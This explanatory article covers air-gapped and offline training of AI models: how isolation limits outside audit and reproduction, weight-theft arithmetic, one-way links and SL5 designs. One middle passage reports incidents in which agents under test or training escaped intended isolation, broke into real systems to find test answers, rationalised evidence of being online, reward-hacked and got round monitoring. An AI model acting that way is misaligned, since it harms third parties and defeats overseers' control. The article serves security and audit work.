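# Air-gapped training of AI models and the limits it places on outside audit and reproduction

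## What air-gapped training, auditing and reproduction mean

Air-gapped training means training an AI model on computers with no connection to any outside network. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, may choose it to keep out thieves and saboteurs, or to keep a half-finished model from acting on other people's systems. Thieves usually want the weights most, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions and without having paid for the training.

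The same separation keeps out people with good reasons to look inside, such as an auditor checking what the developer trained the model on or a scientist checking whether a reported result holds up. How much they can still check depends on what the developer has cut off and what they are trying to establish. People use "air-gapped", "audited" and "reproduced" so loosely that two parties can agree on all three terms while meaning different things by them.

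### Air gaps and weaker forms of isolation

An air gap is a physical separation of a computer system from every outside network, so that data moves only on carried media or through one-way devices. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives a widely used definition that is narrower, describing an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and between which data passes "only manually, under human control". Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk from one to the other. Read strictly, this definition excludes a one-way link (or data diode), a device that lets data travel in one direction only, because nobody carries the data. Anyone told that a site has an air gap should therefore ask whether it also has a one-way link, and which direction data travels through it.

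Definitions of an air gap can also fail to cover wireless connections. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of website security certificates agree on rules, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly" to Shirey's text. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, worried that readers would think software settings were enough to rule out a wireless connection. Josefowitz wanted a stricter test, under which overcoming the separation would require a physical change that leaves visible evidence, such as an unexpected cable or a switch in the wrong position. This test suits auditors because they can check cables and switches on site.

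Much of what developers describe as isolated is not air-gapped. A cluster with filtered connections, for instance, is still connected to a network. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a research cluster that blocks outgoing traffic by default and allows connections only to destinations on an approved list. Its protection depends on the list and the software that enforces it.

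In offline training, the model cannot reach the live internet, though the cluster may still be connected to other networks. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under an October 2026 policy, OpenAI's most advanced models browse a stored copy of the web, while tests keep some outside links. By that account, the policy is offline training and not an air gap.

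A sandbox is narrower still, putting a software barrier around a single program or task on a machine whose other programs may have full network access. In 2024 OpenAI used one such barrier, gVisor, for some of its higher-risk tasks. A developer can also run sandboxes inside an air-gapped site.

If a site is offline only in the sense that the model has no internet access, an auditor may be able to log in from elsewhere. If the site has an air gap, the auditor has to travel there or wait for somebody to carry the evidence out. "Isolated environment" covers both cases, and a "boundary crossing" is any permitted movement of data, equipment or people into or out of an isolated environment.

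In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI objected to the word "airgap", calling it an "underspecified term" that plays down the design work and compromises that connected systems such as AI services require. The company noted that some valuable secrets, such as the contents of a cryptocurrency "cold wallet", can stay off the internet. Weights are harder to keep offline because nearly all their value to society comes from online use and because researchers need them on research machines to develop new models. OpenAI preferred a flexible form of network isolation in which AI systems can work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks. It added that managing computers requires access to them.

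The objection is strong against air-gapping a public chatbot but weaker against air-gapping a training run, which has no customers to serve. The point about management applies to both, because chips fail, software needs updates, and every repair crosses the boundary. It is fair to call any claim of an air gap "underspecified" if it doesn't list these crossings.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for how well a developer protects its models. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill. Each Security Level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a developer needs against the matching category. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) explained that a system at SL1 can fend off amateurs, SL3 deals with cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is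 for a developer that a nation state has made a priority target. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that reaching SL5 could involve steps towards air-gapping. RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not the model's integrity, so a high level does not show that nobody tampered with the training data.

### What happens in a training run, and what it leaves behind

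A training run begins with the developer gathering text, code and other material, filtering out what it does not want, and cutting the rest into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates. The record of this stage includes the collected data (the corpus), lists of the files in it, the filtering code, notes on each source's origin and share of the mix, and the order in which the model processes the documents. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained so that outsiders could check every step. The order of its training documents depended only on the file lists and on a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. Anyone who has the corpus, those lists, the seed and the code that combines them can rebuild the exact sequence.

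Pretraining comes next and uses most of the data. In each step, the model predicts the next token in a batch of text. The program then measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss), calculates how a small change to each weight would alter that error (the gradient), and adjusts all the weights slightly. A run repeats this step a great many times. The developer ends up with the training code and its settings, a log of the loss and the size of the gradients, a history of hardware failures and restarts, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

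To resume a run from a checkpoint, the training program needs the weights, the running averages it uses to set the size of its adjustments, and its exact place in the data. In the Open-1B run, Donaghy and colleagues saved that place as a small record of how many documents the run had consumed from each source, the state of the random-number generator, and the leftover text waiting to go into the next batch. They published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor who receives only the weights can study the model but cannot resume the run from that checkpoint.

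In reinforcement learning, the next stage for most current models, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or finding a fact, and a test program, another model or a person scores each attempt. Training then makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage produces tasks, grading code, scores, more checkpoints, and transcripts of the attempts, called trajectories. Because the model takes actions during this stage, the choice between the live internet and a stored copy has its most direct effect here.

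Trajectories can reveal a lot because they may include the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that it monitors full trajectories, including the reasoning, and encrypts checkpoints. An auditor could therefore ask to see the material that the company's monitors have, but anyone with a copy of a checkpoint, whether an auditor or a thief, would need its key to use it.

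The developer runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, during training and at the end. Each evaluation leaves the questions, the exact prompts and settings, the model's answers, and the scores. A careful developer also records which checkpoint was tested, though this is easy to neglect. Without that record, an outsider cannot tell whether a published score belongs to the model that people are using.

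### Audits, evaluations and levels of access

In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's claims against evidence, including evidence that is not public. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, described auditing more broadly, as a structured assessment of whether an organisation's past or present behaviour fits the relevant principles, regulations or norms. They described third-party auditors as external and independent, which eases the worry that a developer reporting on itself has little incentive to be accurate. They also wanted developers to make claims that evidence could show to be false. An auditor can check a claim such as "We removed all patient records from the training data", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

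That second claim also shows why an evaluation is only one possible part of an audit. A tester can try to get the model to recite a patient record, which would cast doubt on the claim. But if the model recites none, the records may still have been in the data, and the tester may have asked the wrong questions. An auditor with the corpus and the filtering code can search for the records directly, but must then establish that the developer really used that corpus.

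The access level is the extent to which an auditor may use the model, see its records and consult its developer's staff. At the low end, the auditor can only send the model prompts and read its replies. As Donaghy and colleagues point out, people who use a closed model this way cannot learn its architecture or the path its training took. An auditor who has the weights can do more, such as examine the model's internal activity, train it further to see what it can be brought to do, or compare two copies to see whether they match.

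But weights do not include a record of how the model was trained. Several developers publish their weights, and Donaghy and colleagues note that users of those models still cannot know which biases entered during training, some of which are hard to detect until somebody studies the particular subject they affect. Users also cannot know whether a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers and that a few training examples can be enough to plant. To investigate such problems, an auditor needs the training records and probably conversations with the people who kept them.

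### Exact reruns, close reruns and new experiments

Reproduction is an independent party's arrival at the same result. "The same" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

In an exact rerun, an independent party repeats the training and gets bit-for-bit identical weights. This requires the corpus, its order, the code, the settings, the seeds and control over the arithmetic. A match shows that the declared recipe, with nothing added, produced this checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues reserve the word "reproducibility" for runs whose bits match even on different kinds of hardware. They use "determinism" for the weaker property that one machine in an unchanged environment gives the same result every time. A deterministic run can still produce different weights on an outsider's equipment.

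A rerun within a tolerance is a less strict test, in which the second run only has to end up close to the first, as measured by the loss, the test scores or the distance between the two sets of weights, for example. Somebody has to choose the measure and decide how close is close enough, and a tolerance loose enough to allow harmless differences may also allow harmful ones. Donaghy and colleagues warn that the existing statistical checks on training could miss a backdoor in this way, because adding one takes so little data.

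Another team can test a developer's claim with a new experiment, without repeating the original training run. If a developer reports that a certain way of filtering data makes models less willing to help with crimes, another team can filter its own data that way, train its own model and check for the same effect. The team needs a clear description of the method but none of the developer's files. This is often more useful for science than an exact rerun, which would repeat any mistake in the original. However, a new experiment cannot show that the developer used the declared recipe to train its model, which may be what an auditor needs to establish.

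Full audits and reproductions are expensive, so people tend to do partial ones. Open-1B is small by current standards, with 1.6 billion weights, but retraining it still takes too much computation for a single ordinary machine, so its makers ask many volunteers to check individual steps. A replay is a rerun of a chosen stretch of training from a saved checkpoint, to see whether it leads to the next checkpoint.

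### Why two runs of one recipe disagree

A computer given the same program and the same data can produce different weights, mostly because of rounding. Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. The common 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000.

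The order of a calculation therefore matters. In 32-bit arithmetic,

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

because rounding swallows the 1 before the subtraction takes place, whereas

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1.$$

The two lines are the same sum on paper. But floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, so the way the terms are grouped can change the result.

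Training consists largely of long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation, work fast by splitting each sum into parts and adding the parts at the same time. The numbers 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 add up to 2, but a processor that adds them from left to right gets 1. If one unit adds the first two, another adds the last two, and the chip combines the results, it gets 0. If the two large numbers are paired instead, and the two small ones, it gets 2. This example is extreme, and in a real run the results normally differ in the last digits. Different chips group sums differently, as Donaghy and colleagues explain. A cluster that shares a batch among many GPUs must also add up their gradients, so the number of machines and the way they exchange results can change the grouping again. Each training step then starts from the slightly different weights that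 the previous step produced.

Besides rounding, other differences between systems can change the result of a training run. One chip may round once when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, while another rounds twice. Some chips treat extremely small values as zero and others keep them. The same seed gives three different random sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. With conventional software, changing the number of machines working in parallel can also reorder the training data. Donaghy and colleagues removed each of these differences by using one fixed convention everywhere, which slowed the computation somewhat. A developer that did not plan for this at the start cannot offer an outsider an exact rerun on other hardware, even if it is willing to share its files.

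### Evidence and secrets leave by the same routes

A rival or a foreign intelligence service would want most of the same information as an auditor. The data mix, training settings and grading code show how the developer made the model, and someone else could use them to make another. A channel that lets evidence out can also let secrets out. A one-way outbound link prevents anyone from sending commands in through it, but it can carry a stolen file out as easily as an audit log.

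RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expects their size to make theft easier to notice or prevent. A single terabyte would take more than eleven days to pass through a channel limited to one megabyte a second. Size offers less protection for the ideas behind a model. Thiergart observed that a training secret can be a couple of lines of code, which would pass through the same channel in an instant. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some secrets away. An auditor can therefore carry information across the air gap just by remembering it.

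If a site were completely sealed, outsiders would have only the developer's word for what happened inside. Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have good reasons to protect commercial secrets, personal information and systems that others could misuse. They objected to developers using those reasons to avoid scrutiny. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer of a sealed site was doing this.

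## Deciding what the isolation has to stop

Disconnecting a training cluster protects it against some threats much better than others, and each kind of disconnection limits an auditor in a different way. A developer should therefore decide which threats it wants to stop before choosing what to disconnect. The main ones are theft of the weights, theft of the training methods, tampering with the data or code, and a model that acts on outside systems while it is still in training. If only the last of these matters, offline training may be enough. A developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights has a much stronger case for an air gap.

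*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a US government security programme, reproduces RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. An air gap helps against many of these, including attacks on outdated software that someone could otherwise carry out from another country. It does little against bribery, extortion, armed break-ins or equipment that arrives with a flaw. The list also includes digital access to air-gapped networks, so RAND did not treat an air gap as complete protection.

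### Theft of the weights

Isolation protects weights better than it protects a developer's other assets. If no cable or wireless link leads out of the site, a remote intruder cannot copy the weights out. A thief has to visit the site, recruit somebody who works there, or compromise something that passes in and out.

A site may still need an outbound link for logs and other records, in which case the developer can limit its speed. Nevo recommends such limits on the interfaces through which people reach the weights, including the developer's own staff. The time a thief needs is

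$$t = \frac{N \times b}{r}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $b$ is the number of bits that each one occupies, and $r$ is the speed of the link in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes (16 bits) each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, sending it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief who starts in the evening has finished before anyone comes to work. At 1 megabit a second it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

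Half a year is long enough for somebody to notice, and perhaps for the developer to have moved on to a better model. But the figure assumes that the thief wants every weight at full precision. A thief can store the weights in fewer bits, as developers often do to make a model cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality. A tenth of the weights could be useless by itself, but a thief who already has an earlier version of the model, or the openly published model that the developer started from, may need only what has changed since.

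| What leaves the site | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| All the weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A tenth of the compressed weights | 50 gigabytes | 6.7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Training code and settings (illustrative size) | 10 megabytes | 0.08 seconds | 80 seconds |

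A developer that bases its limit on the full 2 terabytes has therefore set it too high. It would do better to work out the smallest file worth stealing and use that to cap the total volume that may leave in a month. The cap has to cover all the links together, because ten links at 1 megabit a second could send 2 terabytes in 18.5 days instead of 185. It also has to cover storage media that people carry out, since a 2-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. A slow link only delays a theft, and the delay helps only if someone is watching the traffic.

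The same arithmetic applies to an auditor. A link of 1 megabit a second carries about 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is enough for many logs and summaries, but a single full checkpoint would take half a year to transfer. Under such a limit, an auditor will probably have to examine the weights on site.

### Theft of the training methods

Speed limits are almost useless for protecting methods, as the last row of the table shows. An air gap still helps by stopping a remote intruder from browsing the code and internal documents. Beyond that, the developer has to limit what each person knows.

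Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* lists OpenAI's measures as offline servers, fingerprint scans, a ban on unapproved internet use, and "information tenting", under which only approved staff may discuss a sensitive project, and only in designated areas. The company reportedly acted because it suspected the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. These measures suit a different threat, because someone can distil a model as an ordinary customer, by sending questions and keeping the answers, without access to the offline servers.

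If compartments of this kind leave each employee knowing only one part of a run, the auditor should ask for several interviews, because no single one will cover all of it.

### Tampering with the data or code

An attacker who can alter the training data or the code might plant a backdoor, weaken the model or ruin the run. Isolation prevents remote changes once the material is inside, but anything brought in later could already have been tampered with. A developer that designed its boundary to prevent theft may not have guarded against this. For example, a one-way link into the site is a good defence against losing the weights, because nothing can leave through it, but it does not stop poisoned documents from entering.

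Nevo argues that companies have too little reason to spend money on preventing tampering. A backdoor planted by a foreign state for use in a future war would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. The same argument makes tampering a good subject for outside audit. Developers can be expected to protect their weights to some extent because they lose money when a rival gets them, but most of the harm from a dormant backdoor would fall on other people.

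### A model in training that acts on outside systems

Most of the public evidence on this threat dates from 2026, and much of it comes from evaluations rather than training. It concerns agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running code and using other tools.

In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on machines meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents being tested exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, got online, and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day.

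Earlier signs did come from training. OpenAI had begun reinforcement learning on several research models in May and June, with internet access switched off for many of the tasks, and the agents found ways to get online anyway. One of its teams saw instances of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month later, on-call staff decided that an evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on the July evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

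The choice of tasks also seems to have mattered. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed over their improvised channel. Agents with no legitimate way to finish a task kept trying, and some probed the isolation boundary. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour separately.

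The disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* clarifies that the models did not escape from anything.

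Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 of those transcripts, picked at random, would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic could search the whole set by machine, but its first search missed a case. A later assessment describes this fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. That is fairly reassuring, although a Claude model did the second stage of the review, and Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have accepted one model's mistaken argument that its surroundings were simulated.

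Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both conclusions can be true, because a working barrier would have prevented the harm without changing the models' tendencies.

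Irregular's environments also failed to isolate a second developer's models. According to a later disclosure by OpenAI, Irregular notified the company on 29 July that its models had reached the public internet during a test that was supposed to be offline.

### The September incident and the decisions to go offline

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls designed so that a single compromised task or service would not be enough to give access to the internet, but another model got through them weeks later.

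This time the model was in training, on an ordinary search task unrelated to hacking. On 20 September an internal research model used a gap in the network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human reviewer responded about three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody ended it by hand.

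During a theft, that delay of two and a half hours would let a link of 1 gigabit a second carry out about 1.1 terabytes, more than half of the trillion-weight model in the example above. A link of 1 megabit a second could carry out about 1.1 gigabytes. A developer should therefore choose its bandwidth limit and its target for stopping a run together.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October. The pause became public on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an incident on 20 September, but a Reuters story republished by KSL as *OpenAI resumes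 frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates that incident to 2 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because 机器之心 also gives it and reports an 11-day pause, which fits a restart on 1 October.

OpenAI announced its offline training policy on 23 October. The company presented it as a judgement about current conditions, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Bloomberg story, quotes OpenAI as calling offline training the responsible choice given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and infrastructure security. The ban on Internet access is to last until OpenAI considers its safeguards strong enough. A model in development may not yet have completed its safety training, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier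 model training environment* gives as one reason for greater caution during training.

Anthropic had taken a narrower step earlier that month, which applied to its internal evaluations and not to training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for those evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites.

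OpenAI's own tests show how far offline training is from an air gap. After July, it reduced the number of connections a model might use to get online but kept some for measurements, logging and identity checks. It then red-teamed the training environment by having agents attack it. In nearly all of the remaining services, the agents found weaknesses that gave them some limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched its software, tightened its network restrictions and informed the suppliers. Outside auditors would ask for the logs and measurements that such connections carry, but the developer must defend every connection it keeps open for this purpose from the model.

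Going offline also makes the environment less realistic. A model that has only seen stored pages may behave differently on live ones, so an auditor should find out which kind produced a reported result. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access gives a test against the risks.

### What isolation leaves untouched

Insiders are the most obvious gap because they already work inside the boundary. RAND's list includes bribing or extorting them and getting a candidate hired into the company. An air gap probably makes insiders more attractive targets, because an attacker who can't get in remotely needs someone with physical access. Nevo recommends stricter screening and interfaces that prevent even authorised staff from copying the weights out or changing them alone.

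Hardware and software can be compromised before they reach the site. Nevo wants the US government to trace AI components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping routes where somebody could tamper with them. Compromised software can spread faster than compromised hardware. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it during the hour or so it was there. An isolated site that imports new packages automatically could also have taken it in. Holding new packages for inspection would have given the site a chance to catch it.

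Poisoned data is harder to stop, because the developer may have collected it long before sealing the site, and disconnecting the cluster leaves it in place. Sealing the corpus does help an auditor, because nobody outside can alter it afterwards. If the developer also controls changes from inside, the auditor can search the same documents that the model learned from.

Once a developer releases a model, people can copy much of what it does by collecting its outputs, however well protected the training was. Release also opens other routes to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, quotes the company as saying that the reported access was through a supplier's environment. Precautions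 at the training site would not have prevented access by that route.

Finally, isolation does not stop a model from learning to behave badly. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during one training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more willing to use similar techniques later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct test of this idea, in which the company trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn a high score by cheating. The resulting model was willing to break out of a simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

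This result should worry anyone who relies on containment alone, because flawed training environments are common. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities to cheat. Isolating the cluster limits what a badly trained model can do during the run, but the developer then releases the model to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats containment during research as the first of several layers. It adds alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and further protections when the public does.

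Checkpoints let a developer undo training that taught a model unwanted behaviour. In February, Anthropic saw signs of cheating in a reinforcement learning run, went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned to cheat, and discarded three days of training. An auditor who wants to know what a model might have learned should ask whether the developer rolled back the run, and why.

### Testing the isolation

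Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test environments were offline. They were wrong about some of them as early as January, but neither found out until July, when Anthropic reviewed its transcripts because of an incident at a competitor. Two of the organisations whose systems the models had entered had not noticed either. A developer who says in good faith that a system is isolated can be mistaken, so an auditor should test the claim.

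The basic test takes little effort. Someone tries to reach the outside world from the machine that will run the model's code, by every route it has, and records the result. Anthropic acknowledged that checking all the access paths before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for a way out under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, which addresses the pressure that OpenAI's unsolved tasks appear to have created.

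Testing the isolation against a determined attempt to break out costs more. OpenAI's red-teaming agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. They also passed information between tasks that were supposed to be isolated from each other, although in most of those tests the researchers had given them part of the method. OpenAI has since added large-scale red-teaming to the case it must make before future reinforcement learning runs on its most advanced models. Few outside auditors could pay for an exercise of that size, but they can ask to see the developer's results and repeat a sample of the attacks to check that the fixes work.

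The alarm and the stop need separate tests. On 20 September the alarm worked and the reviewer responded quickly, but the run continued. An auditor on site can ask the developer to trigger a harmless violation and time how long the run takes to end.

Any result applies only to the system as it was when tested. In October, METR and Redwood Research published an evaluation of OpenAI's internal monitoring as it was in July and August, and reported gaps that could have let hundreds of recent actions go unmonitored. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the gaps that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

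## Building an isolated environment and listing what must cross its boundary

Nobody can test a boundary properly without knowing what is supposed to cross it. A developer should list those things while building the environment, because every decision about rooms, networks and supplies adds items to the list or removes them.

One detailed public design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level, SL5, by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a developer that trains and uses its models on an air-gapped network. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft adds to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and concentrates on what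 takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The June update, the group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practice among leading developers falls short of SL5, so the design is a plan rather than a description of an existing site.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far asked for less. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's July draft of SP 800-239, mentions air gaps once, listing "sometimes physical air-gapping" with encryption, access control and monitoring as ways to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. It adds that some high-security data centres can limit the speed of the gateways through which data enters and leaves. Its model data centre includes a zone for outside connections, and it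 leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain to separate work. The draft therefore gives useful warnings to someone planning a strict air gap, but doesn't explain how to build one.

### The site and its staff

Thiergart and colleagues start from ICD 705, the directive that US intelligence agencies follow when they build rooms for secret material. They divide a site into Red Zones, where people and machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an unbroken enclosure, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague, and they may not bring in wireless devices. Racks that process the protected weights need shielding rated at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of a stray radio signal by a factor of ten billion.

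These rules apply to offices as well as data centres. A researcher in San Francisco may use the network from an office there, but that office must also be a Red Zone.

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. People at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff one level down, needs a continuous escort from someone at the highest level, who logs what they do. The developer repeats background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a top-level custodian.

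These rules create a staffing problem. If every desk on the network is in a Red Zone, every researcher needs either the highest clearance or a permanent escort. That clearance is meant for custodians of the weights, so a developer with thousands of researchers would have to grant it to far more people than intended, or relax the rule for offices with no access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

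Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification means much. Until that changes, an auditor should inspect the rooms rather than accept the certificate as proof.

### Separate networks

The outer network in this design is not connected to any external network. It contains Weight Enclaves, groups of machines that hold the protected weights and do everything that uses them directly, such as training the model, running it and studying its internal activity. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that staff have tested, signed and put on an approved list. Nobody may write code interactively there. Researchers try out new ideas elsewhere on the outer network, where experiments written by AI models run in confined machines with few privileges.

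Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but they also want a connection that carries code into an enclave and answers out, at a speed limited by the hardware. Strictly speaking, the air gap is at the edge of the outer network, and the speed-limited connection separates the enclave from the rest of that network. An auditor who is told that the weights are "air-gapped" should ask which of these two boundaries the developer means.

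The authors acknowledge that the speed limit protects the weights only if the weights are much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave. They have not settled on a figure. To save capacity, they suggest summarising results inside the enclave or removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them. Removing the reasoning would discard some of the best evidence of why a model acted as it did, so the developer should keep complete transcripts inside.

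The network that administrators use for repairs is easy to forget. As Guo and Tomlinson explain, each server contains a small controller that lets staff remotely restart the server, change its start-up settings and update its firmware. These controllers work independently of the server's operating system and have their own network. If that network has a route to the outside, the site has no air gap, even if the training network has no external cable. The systems that run the power and cooling also need to be checked for outside connections.

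### One-way links

A typical one-way link is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving end has nothing that can send light back, so no software fault can reverse the flow. A firewall gives a weaker guarantee because it is software that someone can misconfigure.

The drawback is that the sender never learns whether the data arrived. In an ordinary transfer, the receiving computer reports missing pieces and the sender transmits them again. Over a one-way link, the sender has to allow for losses in advance. Suppose a 10-gigabyte archive of logs travels as 6.7 million packets of 1,500 bytes each, and one packet in a million goes missing. The expected number of missing packets is

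$$6.7 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{-6} = 6.7$$

and the archive has only about a 0.1% chance of arriving whole. If the sender transmits every packet twice, and the losses are independent, the expected number that go missing both times is

$$6.7 \times 10^{6} \times (10^{-6})^2 = 6.7 \times 10^{-6}$$

or roughly one damaged archive in 150,000. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the sender should leave some time between the two copies. It should also send a checksum, a short code computed from the file, which lets the receiver detect damage.

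A site's operators may want one-way links both into and out of it, but if the same machines serve both links, together they can form an ordinary two-way connection. Using separate machines for each link, with a check between them, reduces that risk.

Thiergart and colleagues mention one-way hardware only in passing, which leaves the choice to the developer. The outward link is more valuable for an audit. If it delivers logs to an outside party as the run writes them, the developer cannot later withdraw or edit them. The developer could still leave something out before sending, so an auditor needs to know how the system selects the logs.

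### Carried media and incoming data

Transfers too large for a link have to go on disks. For movements between enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted media and "appropriate physical safeguards", and expect developers to follow existing government rules as well. A sensible routine would be to number each disk, have two people sign for it, send the decryption key by another route, and use a dedicated machine for copying. Once a disk has been inside, it should stay there until staff destroy it. An auditor can easily check the resulting register, because the disks in the safe and the destruction records should account for every number.

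All data from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there scans training documents, code, configuration files, images and prompts for poisoned training examples and other content designed to mislead a model. Anything suspicious or unclear goes into quarantine, where people review all of it, or a sample if there is too much.

The paper states that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that the problem may not be solved in time. The developer must therefore record which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can rescan the data when detectors improve. An auditor can use the same record to find data that entered under an old detector and was never rescanned.

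### Local copies of software and the web

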